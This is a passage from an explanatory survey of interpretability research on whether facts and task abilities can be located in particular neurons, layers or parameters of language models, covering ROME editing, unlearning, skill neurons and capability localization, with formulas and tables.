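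Meng and colleagues also restored several adjacent MLP layers at once, which made the peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of those layers' separate effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. The middle layers probably matter for recalling facts, but how sharp the peak is depends a lot on the settings. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects, measuring the gap in scores, and trying single layers first.

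### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues then tested their hypothesis by editing the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that returns a value for each key. In ROME, a key is the pattern of activations across all the layer's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues give each neuron its own key.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short texts that end with the subject. This gives the key $k_*$. It then searches by gradient descent for a layer output $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible:

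$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which neurons tend to be active together. Including it in the edit calculation reduces the damage to common patterns of activation.

The two-neuron layer from the first section can illustrate the arithmetic. Its activations were $(2, 1)$ and its output was $(3, 2)$, where the second number supports "Toronto". Suppose the edit requires an output of $(3, 7)$, and ignore $C$. Then $\Lambda = (0, 5)/5 = (0, 1)$. Neuron 1's output vector gains $2 \times (0, 1)$ and neuron 2's gains $1 \times (0, 1)$, so they become $(1.5, 2.5)$ and $(0, 2)$. The layer now adds $(3, 7)$, the stream becomes $(5, 8)$, and "Toronto" has a probability of 0.95. Both neurons changed, so the success of the edit doesn't show which neuron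 held the fact. Neuron 1 will now also add more support for "Toronto" on any other prompt that activates it, and $C$ is meant to limit this kind of damage.

ROME worked very well on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Dai and colleagues' method of editing knowledge neurons made the new answer more probable than the old one in only 28.7 per cent of cases, up from 22.2 per cent before any edit.

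The edits also worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. They carried over to new wordings best at layer 18, close to the peak in the trace. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), introduced MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can make about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT requires only the closest fit.

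### Tracing scores and editing success

Tracing and editing agreed when their results were averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also predict the best layer to edit for that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, gets right.

They edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time. An edit's rewrite score was the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. A layer's tracing score was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the five MLP layers around it.

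At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse when tracing found more of the fact there. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits within that range still worked.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent, the tracing score 1.6 per cent, and the two together 94.8 per cent.

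The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers to explain. The last layer should be an exception, because no attention comes after it to carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Scores on reworded prompts left more for tracing to explain, since the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of their variance. Adding the tracing score raised this to 30.3 per cent, which is still a very small improvement.

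Inserting a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, using ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table gives the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that they could explain for two of these methods.

| Aim of the edit | ROME, layer only | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer only | Fine-tuning five layers, layer and tracing |
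|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Give the answer from the corrupted run | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Make the correct answer unlikely | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Make the correct answer more likely | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Give the correct answer despite noise on the subject | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The last problem closely resembles causal tracing, and even there the tracing score added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing layers instead of restoring them. Their traces used noise and probabilities, so a better trace might predict more, but it would have to predict much more to help in choosing a layer.

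### How an edit can work in the wrong place

The model's answer depends on the sum of what many layers add to the residual stream. If layer 18 raises the score of "Seattle" by 3 more than the score of "Paris", an edit at layer 6 can outweigh this without changing layer 18, by causing a shift of more than 3 toward "Paris". ROME finds such a shift automatically, because it runs the rest of the model and adjusts $v_*$ until "Paris" scores highest. An edit can also change the representation of the subject early on, so that later layers retrieve different information about it.

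Hase and colleagues summarise this explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They offer it as a hypothesis, but note that swapping a transformer's layers around usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit at one of these layers shows that the layer can hold a fact, not that the fact was there before. It may show only that the layer can hold an association between words, since the ROME edits that Niu and colleagues tested often failed to carry over to related expressions.

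The same problem affects other units and behaviours. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They began with an existing method that picks the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones, where it often had no noticeable effect.

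Wang and Veitch then trained the intervention on pairs of true and false answers instead of fixing it in advance. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained intervention worked about as well as training the whole model's attention outputs. But it often worked just as well at the random heads that had looked useless before. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as the whole set. None of these five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

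Their intervention writes only through the chosen heads, but it isn't entirely local, because its strength at each moment depends on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. The location also made some difference, since the other 19 single heads did worse. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in the usual comparison with random units. When Dai and colleagues edited random neurons, the new answer never appeared, but they applied the same fixed formula to every neuron. A fair comparison would use the best possible edit for the random neurons.

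### Removing a fact instead of overriding it

An override may be enough to make a model give a new answer. Removing private or dangerous information also requires that users can't recover the old answer, even by asking in a different format or retraining the model a little. Location could matter more for removal, since an override leaves the original information in place.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue against generalizing Hase and colleagues' result. They say methods such as causal tracing tend to find the components that turn knowledge into an answer, and that the earlier MLP layers that look the knowledge up are a better target. To find these layers for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the hidden states, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. In three models with seven to nine billion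 parameters, they then trained only those layers to make the model give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited elsewhere, with an advantage of more than 40 per cent. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 per cent of the removed information when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose which components to edit, but only about 20 per cent when they had edited the lookup layers.

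A third test, in which classifiers could no longer detect the old sport in the hidden states, is less convincing because Guo and colleagues had used similar classifiers to choose the layers. Their comparisons also included random MLP components, so the advantage doesn't come just from editing MLPs. But the retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks, and when they changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most choices of location did about equally well. Their results also support Hase and colleagues on causal tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better than training the whole model.

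Later work disagrees about how far this extends. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on removal methods that change only selected parameters. It rejects the assumption that restricting changes this way in itself makes removal effective. This could mean that location doesn't matter, or that the methods select the wrong parameters.

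Boglioni and colleagues can separate these explanations because they know which weights store the personal details in their models. They restricted a simple removal method to those weights. In the billion-parameter model, this suppressed email addresses slightly better than the best standard method and harmed the model's general abilities less. They then retrained the edited models on other people's details and prompted them up to 200 times for each deleted address. Models edited with the restricted method leaked the fewest addresses, while those edited with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, leaked a large share.

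Targeting the right location can help a great deal in removing information, at least when training has confined that information to known weights. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, the best standard method resisted retraining just as well. In models with ordinary training, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that existing removal methods barely change the weight vectors that encode a concept, and that directly ablating those vectors removes the associated knowledge.

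An edit's side effects depend on more than its location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares different models with the same data and the same three removal methods. With every method, models that represent the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lose less of the wanted knowledge. If the two kinds of knowledge share much of their structure, even a perfectly located edit may damage both.

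The relevant components can also change during training, so a location found beforehand may be out of date by the end. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which components will matter after the update. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) restores activations on 128 pairs of prompts to find the relevant weight matrices, then uses gradients to choose individual weights inside them. The paper claims a causal role only for the matrices, because it never tests the individual weights by intervention.

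## Do tasks have their own neurons?

Researchers looking for a task's neurons can average over thousands of examples, whereas for a fact they usually have only a handful of wordings. Averaging makes the names and phrases in any single example matter less to the result, but it keeps everything the examples have in common. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, the examples all require a judgement of sentiment, but they also share a prompt layout and two possible answers.

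### Predicting the answer from one neuron

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, studied RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT with the same number of neurons. They adapted it to seven tasks by prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This method places 127 extra vectors in front of the text and adjusts them until the model fills in a blank with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative". RoBERTa's attention works in both directions, so the positions of these vectors can receive information from the text that follows.

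To score a neuron, they computed its average activation $\bar{a}$ at one of these positions over the training sentences. They then treated the neuron as a classifier that guesses label 1 when its activation is above this average and label 0 otherwise. If $a_j$ is the activation on sentence $j$ and $y_j$ is the correct label, the score is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{1}[a_j > \bar{a}] = y_j\big], \qquad \mathrm{Pred} = \max(\mathrm{Acc},\ 1 - \mathrm{Acc}),$$

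where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a neuron's average is 0.4. A review that takes it to 0.7 counts as a guess of "positive", and one that takes it to 0.1 counts as "negative". A neuron that is right only 8 per cent of the time scores 0.92, because reversing its guesses would make it right that often. Wang and colleagues took each neuron's best score among the 127 positions, averaged it over five separately tuned prompts, and called the top neurons skill neurons.

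The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the two tasks with three labels (tweets and MNLI), the researchers combined the best neurons for two yes-or-no questions.

| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Best neurons, tuned prompt | Best neurons, handwritten prompt | Best neurons, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 83.3 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 75.1 | 58.0 |
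| Sentiment of tweets | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
| Business or sport? (AG News) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| Company or athlete? (DBpedia) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 60.9 |

On five of the seven tasks, a single neuron was about as accurate as the whole model. Luck can't explain this accuracy, even though the search covered millions of combinations of neuron and position, because the results for an untrained model were poor.

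Wang and colleagues conclude that the neurons acquire these roles during the original training, and that prompt tuning only makes them visible. The film review results fit this conclusion, since the neurons predict the label fairly well even with a handwritten prompt. The MNLI results fit it less well. With a handwritten prompt, the best neurons predict the correct label 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, so the tuned vectors may give the neurons information about the answer that they didn't carry before. The two topic tasks are also poor evidence of a skill, since the response of any neuron sensitive to sport could predict the label.

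To test whether the model depends on the neurons that predict its answers, Wang and colleagues added random noise to those neurons' activations, starting with the highest-ranked. Accuracy on the tweets fell much further than when they added noise to neurons in random order, and the same was true of the other tasks. Neurons ranked on film reviews also mattered more for tweets than neurons ranked on other kinds of task.

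They also came closer to testing sufficiency than most studies of facts. In the top nine layers, they kept only the best 2 per cent of neurons active and fixed the rest at their average activations. After they tuned prompts for this reduced model, it scored 89.3 per cent on SST-2 and 70.0 per cent on MNLI, losses of 2.5 and 6.8 points. However, the attention heads and the bottom three layers still worked normally, so these neurons were sufficient only with much of the model intact.

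### Grafting a task into an untuned model

A neuron's activation depends on the input and on many parameters elsewhere in the network. For this reason, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for a task in the parameters themselves. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, which changes parameters throughout the model, and searched for a few changes that would be enough by themselves. They then copied only those changes into the original model, which they call grafting:

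$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{original}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all parameters, $\gamma$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Suppose fine-tuning changes three parameters from $(0.50, -0.20, 0.10)$ to $(0.53, -0.19, 0.11)$. With the mask $(1, 0, 0)$, the grafted model has parameters $(0.53, -0.20, 0.10)$.

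There are too many possible masks to try them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues searched for a good one by gradient descent. They started with the parameters that had changed most, let each mask entry take values between 0 and 1, and adjusted the entries to reduce errors on the task. Choosing parameters only by how much they had changed worked much worse.

The final masks kept fewer than 8,500 parameters, or 0.01 per cent of the model, and recovered at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy with the larger training sets. On tasks with one sentence per input, average accuracy was 91.3 per cent after grafting and 92 per cent after full fine-tuning. On tasks with two sentences, the averages were 80.9 and 84.3 per cent. In GPT-2, 0.05 per cent of the parameters were enough to recover the same 95 per cent.

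The grafts also generalise beyond the dataset used for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to judge opinions in news articles did poorly on film reviews, but the grafted version did at least 5 per cent better.

But a graft shows where a small change can add a task, and the grafted model may still rely mostly on its original parameters to perform it. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the parameters outside the mask to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even if the mask kept 90 per cent of the parameters. Perhaps the grafted parameters mainly connect features that RoBERTa already has, such as positive and negative wording, to the task's labels.

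A model can also store the same task in different parameters. Each layer has constants called biases, which make up about 0.1 per cent of the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, grafting only the biases didn't work well, so the task was not stored in them. But fine-tuning only the biases gave a score of 92.4 per cent on SST-2, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning.

The training algorithm also mattered. The grafts worked after fine-tuning with SGD, a simple form of gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a more elaborate and very common algorithm, they found no small graft that performed well unless they had penalized the total change in the parameters. Small grafts did appear when they used AdamW to train on several tasks at once. The model learns the task equally well in all these cases, so how concentrated the task looks depends on how the researchers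 trained the model. This resembles the problem with editing facts, and later studies avoid it by examining models without training them on the task.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that lower a model's score on a task as well as those that raise it. Their method, NeuronLLM, turns every task into multiple-choice questions with four options. They tested it on LLaMA 2 (7B and 13B) and Baichuan 2-7B, all from 2023. The tasks were classifying names by type, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

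A model can pick the right letter by luck, so they made three versions of each question with the options in different orders. For each version, they computed every neuron's integrated-gradients score for the probability of the correct letter relative to the other three, then added each neuron's scores across the versions. They repeated this for five questions per task, discarded neurons that helped on some questions and hindered on others, and kept the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring neurons.

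To damage performance, they set helpful neurons to zero and doubled the activations of harmful ones, changing 100 neurons in total (at most 0.03 per cent of the model's neurons). The table shows what percentage of its accuracy each model lost on average.

| Model | Best mix of helpful and harmful neurons | Helpful neurons only | Neurons common to several tasks | Dai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
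| LLaMA 2-7B | 51.4 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54.2 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 33.0 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 5.4 |

Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. Reversing the intervention, by doubling the helpful neurons and zeroing the harmful ones, improved accuracy by 16.7, 22.8 and 9.2 per cent. The figures for the best mix somewhat overstate the effect, because Li and colleagues tried mixes from all helpful to all harmful neurons in steps of 10 per cent and reported the best one for each task.

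The column for common neurons covers those that the method selected for more than one task. In Baichuan 2-7B, changing 100 of them did nearly as much damage as changing the best mix of neurons for each task, and in LLaMA 2-7B it did three-quarters as much. Much of the damage that looks specific to one task is therefore the loss of something that several tasks need.

One possibility is that the damage impaired the model's ability to choose an answer letter. In LLaMA 2-7B, it reduced accuracy to about 28 per cent on three of the tasks and 19 per cent on sentiment. A model that always answered "A" would get about 25 per cent, regardless of the knowledge it contained.

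When Li and colleagues excluded the common neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. Some had opposite effects on different tasks. Adjusting 500 neurons in LLaMA 2-7B to improve commonsense reasoning raised accuracy on that task by 10.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on sentiment by 18.3 per cent. Since both tasks used the same multiple-choice format, a general effect on answering such questions can't explain the opposite effects.

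### Neurons common to seven tasks

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with between 4 and 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS-20B. They compared Chinese, American and Swiss law with school mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation. Besides MLP neurons, they scored individual numbers in the attention heads' queries, keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, many of the important units were in the queries and keys, so these results are only partly about neurons in the usual sense.

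Researchers multiplied each unit's activation by its gradient, averaged the result over a task's training questions, and set the top 0.5 per cent of units to zero. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced accuracy from 86.4 to 0.2 per cent on mathematics and from 87.5 to 0.8 per cent on physical reasoning. Zeroing random units left accuracy on mathematics at 84.7 per cent.

That second result is suspiciously low. The physical reasoning questions have only two options, so a model with no knowledge of the physical world could still get about half of them right by guessing. A score near zero probably means the model stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. The experiment may have removed the model's ability to respond properly along with, or instead of, its ability to reason.

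Onami and colleagues then checked how zeroing each task's units affected the other six tasks. In three models (Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B), the damage was mostly limited to the task the units came from. In both Qwen3 models, it spread to nearly every task. In Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, zeroing the units for most tasks also damaged other tasks, but zeroing the mathematics units did not.

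They next removed from each list the units that appeared on all seven lists. The number removed ranged from none of 1,305 in GPT-OSS-20B to 2,055 of 5,570 in Llama 3.1 8B. After this, the damage was mostly limited to the original task in all seven models. In Qwen3-14B, 474 of 8,396 units were on every list, so a small part of the list had caused the damage to other tasks.

This is good evidence that a list of important units mixes general ones with more specific ones. How specific the rest are is less certain, for two reasons:

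- The result depends on the cut-off. When Onami and colleagues zeroed the top 1 per cent, nearly every task collapsed. They chose 0.5 per cent because task-specific units showed up most clearly there.
- Some models did badly before any intervention. GPT-OSS-20B scored 5.0 per cent on medicine, which rose to 23.0 per cent after they zeroed random units. Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.8 per cent on physical reasoning. These are two of the three models in which the units looked task-specific from the start.

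The three legal tasks shared relatively many units in most of the models, and damaging the units for one task tended to harm performance on the others slightly. Onami and colleagues suggest that some units serve legal reasoning across jurisdictions, because the questions cover three legal systems and are in Chinese, English and German. But in four models the legal units also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical reasoning. All five tasks are multiple-choice, whereas in mathematics and translation the model writes out its answers. This shared format could explain much of the overlap, though not in GPT-OSS-20B, where the legal units overlapped with those for mathematics and medicine.

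### Subject, format or answer?

The neurons that researchers find for a task may reflect its subject matter, the layout of its prompts or the words the model is about to produce. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) ran into this problem in a pilot experiment described in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. When they gave models complete multiple-choice questions, the vectors at the last token grouped by the letter the model was going to choose rather than by the question's subject. They then used only the text of the questions, without the answer options.

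Wang and colleagues directly tested the influence of the answer words by repeating their search with random words in place of labels such as "Positive". The rankings of neurons had an average correlation of 0.87, so the neurons they found are unlikely to merely promote a certain label. Li and colleagues reordered the options, which similarly tests the influence of the answer letters, but this left the text of the options unchanged, and their sentiment questions always offered the same four.

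Neurons can also promote all possible answers at once. Li and colleagues showed this by selecting neurons with the scoring step of Chen, Dejl and Toni's method, which uses the probability of the correct letter among all words in the vocabulary. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability of all four letters in 272 of 300 questions. This happened in 47 questions when the neurons were selected with Li and colleagues' own method, which compares the letters with one another.

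Ruling out subject matter is harder, since a neuron that responds to unpleasant words would classify reviews well without performing the whole task. Wang and colleagues examined the words most and least associated with their top neuron for film reviews and concluded that they had nothing to do with sentiment, but their lists suggest otherwise. The words least similar to the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus" and "unnatural", and those that activate it least include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers".

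Panigrahi and colleagues saw the influence of format when they trained one model on eight tasks and grafted one task at a time. The graft for QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, also helped the model recognise questions with the same meaning. They suggest this is because both tasks have questions in their inputs. Format may especially affect methods like CGVST, which finds task neurons from gradients at special tokens such as separators (*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, 2025).

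Researchers can separate a task from its format by keeping the task the same and changing the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. They found attention heads that served the same task under both kinds of prompt, and whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. How strongly a prompt activated these heads helped explain how well the model did. So at least some task-specific units don't depend on one format. However, these heads seem to identify the task, and other parts of the model may carry it out.

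Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, combine several of these controls. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and built pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A neuron's score is

$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient},$$

where $z$ is its activation on each prompt, and the gradient measures how the gap between the scores of the two answers changes with that activation. A neuron that responds only to the layout has the same activation on both prompts and scores zero. The correct answer does change within each pair, so neurons that promote particular answers can still score highly.

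The researchers took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompt. Accuracy on other tasks in the same broad domain, such as language or formal reasoning, fell by an average of 25.9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for tasks in other domains. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons, and arithmetic problems in digits and in words used the same ones. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of this, because GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else when given the same prompts.

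Armstrong and colleagues found less evidence that school and university subjects have their own neurons. In three models with a total of 939,008 neurons, they divided each neuron's average activation on one subject area by the sum of its averages on all four. A neuron that responds equally to all four areas scores 0.25 for each. No neuron exceeded 0.60, and 99 per cent were below 0.39. When they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in the same way, about 1 per cent of neurons exceeded 0.60.

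The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by activation, which poorly predicted a neuron's influence in Dai and colleagues' experiments. A neuron can be active in every subject but affect the answer in only one. Their four areas also do not match the kinds of reasoning that Han and colleagues separate, since a biology question and a history question may both require little more than recall. The neurons that Han and colleagues found are not specific to single tasks either, because disabling the neurons for one task considerably worsened performance on related tasks.

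## Can capabilities be located where single facts cannot?

Huang and colleagues argue that no existing method can locate a single fact in a language model, but that researchers can locate a capability such as mathematics in fewer than one neuron in 300. Much of their case rests on two measurements of overlap between sets of neurons. The neurons that attribution picked out for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3 per cent on average, while the neurons for two halves of a set of school mathematics problems overlapped by 96.4 per cent.

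*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) cites this result as identifying a small group of neurons associated with shared capabilities. It discusses the result alongside *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, which searches for capabilities in attention heads.

### Five wordings of one fact

For the first percentage, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 facts from CounterFact and had GPT-4o reword each one four times. One pair of prompts was "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is", both answered by "French". A method that finds where the model stores this fact should return nearly the same place for both prompts. They ran three methods on GPT-J, separately for each wording.

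| Method | What it returns for a prompt | Average overlap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 15.3 neurons on average | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing, as used with ROME | The three highest-scoring layers | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | A chain of components with 1.6% of the model's parameters | 7.2% |

The knowledge circuits method cuts the connections between components one by one and keeps those whose loss makes the answer less likely.

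The paper's introduction assigns these figures differently, with 37.3 per cent for causal tracing, 27.5 per cent for knowledge neurons and 32.7 per cent for circuits. The figures in the table come from the results section and also appear in Huang and colleagues' conference slides, so they are probably right. The limitations appendix also describes the study as using GPT-2 and not trying Llama 2, but most of the paper's tables report results for Llama 2. These slips don't affect the argument, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single number.

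The observed overlap of 37.3 per cent is roughly 11,000 times what chance would produce. GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons, so two random lists of 15 would share about 0.003 per cent of their neurons. The comparison is much less favourable for causal tracing, because two random choices of three layers out of 28 already overlap by 11 per cent. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) make this comparison with chance a standard part of their protocol in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They looked for neurons that predict false answers, and found ten using general trivia and eight using biomedical questions. Four neurons were on both lists, and the probability of that happening by chance was about 2 in 100 million billion.

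Methods for locating facts also don't usually rely on one wording. Dai and colleagues filtered out neurons that appeared for only a few wordings. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses several questions for each fact and keeps the neurons that more than a set percentage of them share. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) reports that edits work better when researchers search for neurons with paraphrases than with a single sentence. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how unstable the lists of neurons are without the filters meant to stabilize them.

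They also tested whether the located neurons matter more than random ones, again in GPT-J but with facts from the zsRE dataset. The table gives the share of facts for which each intervention had the expected effect.

| Intervention and expected effect | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling activations makes the answer more likely | 85.1% | 72.3% |
| Zeroing activations makes the answer less likely | 72.4% | 82.6% |

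The second row counts only the direction of the change, which can make the evidence against knowledge neurons look stronger than it is. A fall in probability from 0.4000 to 0.3999 counts as much as a fall from 0.40 to 0.28, and zeroing about 15 random neurons out of 459,000 will usually cause a very small change. The test therefore can't show that random neurons have effects of similar size. Still, zeroing the located neurons made the answer more likely for 27.4 per cent of facts, which is odd because attribution had picked those neurons for supporting the answer. Perhaps the neurons interact, as they may in *Darkness Visible*.

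Huang and colleagues also found that ROME edits worked about as well in other layers as in the usual one, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. When they ran the knowledge circuits alone, the top prediction was correct for only 12.3 per cent of facts. The circuits that succeeded contained 2.6 per cent of the model's parameters on average, which is arguably a lot for one fact.

### The same sum as arithmetic and as code

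The bridge from facts to capabilities is an experiment with 1,000 pairs of prompts, which Huang and colleagues call decoupling. As in the "1+1=?" example, one prompt in each pair asks for the answer to a sum and the other asks for Python code for it. The researchers found the neurons for each prompt with Dai and colleagues' method and reported three overlaps:

- 15.6 per cent between the two prompts in a pair
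- 7.3 per cent among all the prompts that ask for an answer
- 8.6 per cent among all the prompts that ask for code

The researchers conclude that the parameters correspond to what a set of data has in common. But the figures, taken at face value, suggest the opposite, because prompts with the same sum overlap more than prompts that call for the same ability.

But the figures aren't comparable. According to the paper's formula, the first is an average over pairs, while the other two count only the neurons that are on every list. Suppose three prompts have ten neurons each, every two lists share four, and one neuron is on all three. The average over pairs is 40 per cent and the overlap among all three is 10 per cent. Adding more prompts can only shrink the second number. (The formula also divides by the number of neurons in the model. In GPT-J, 15.6 per cent of that would be more than 70,000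 neurons, so the percentages are presumably shares of the lists.)

If these lists were as short as those for facts, 7.3 per cent would be about one neuron that appears for all 1,000 sums. Such a neuron could be important for arithmetic, or it could appear for almost any prompt, like the recurring neurons in *Darkness Visible*. Huang and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities by comparing pairs of prompts that ask for different sums, which would have given a figure to compare with the 15.6 per cent.

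The two prompts in a pair also have different correct outputs, a number and a piece of code. Attribution measures a neuron's effect on the probability of the output, so the lists of neurons would differ even if the model computed the sum the same way for both prompts.

### Averaging over a dataset

To find capability neurons, Huang and colleagues keep Dai and colleagues' attribution score but average it over a whole dataset. They call this Commonality Neuron Localization. For neuron $i$ and a dataset $D$ of questions $x$ with answers $y$, the score is

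$$\mathrm{Score}_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{m=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{Attr}_i(y_m \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}).$$

The inner sum adds up the neuron's integrated-gradients scores for each token of the answer, given the question and the preceding answer tokens. This lets the method handle a worked solution, whereas the original method needs a one-word answer.

A neuron makes the list if its score is far from the average score of all neurons:

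$$|\mathrm{Score}_i - \mathrm{mean}| > \sigma \cdot \mathrm{var}.$$

The usual setting is $\sigma = 6$. The last term is probably the standard deviation. The paper calls it the variance, but using the variance would make the list depend on the units of the score. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the list can include neurons that make the correct answer less likely as well as those that make it more likely.

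About 490 of Llama2-7B's 352,000 neurons pass this threshold for GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. If the scores followed a bell curve, a model of this size would almost certainly have no neuron that far from the average. The scores are therefore concentrated in a small number of neurons, though this does not show what those neurons do.

Huang and colleagues then split the examples from each dataset into two halves, found the neurons for each half and measured the overlap.

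| Dataset | Examples in each half | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 800 | 96.4% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 350 | 94.3% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
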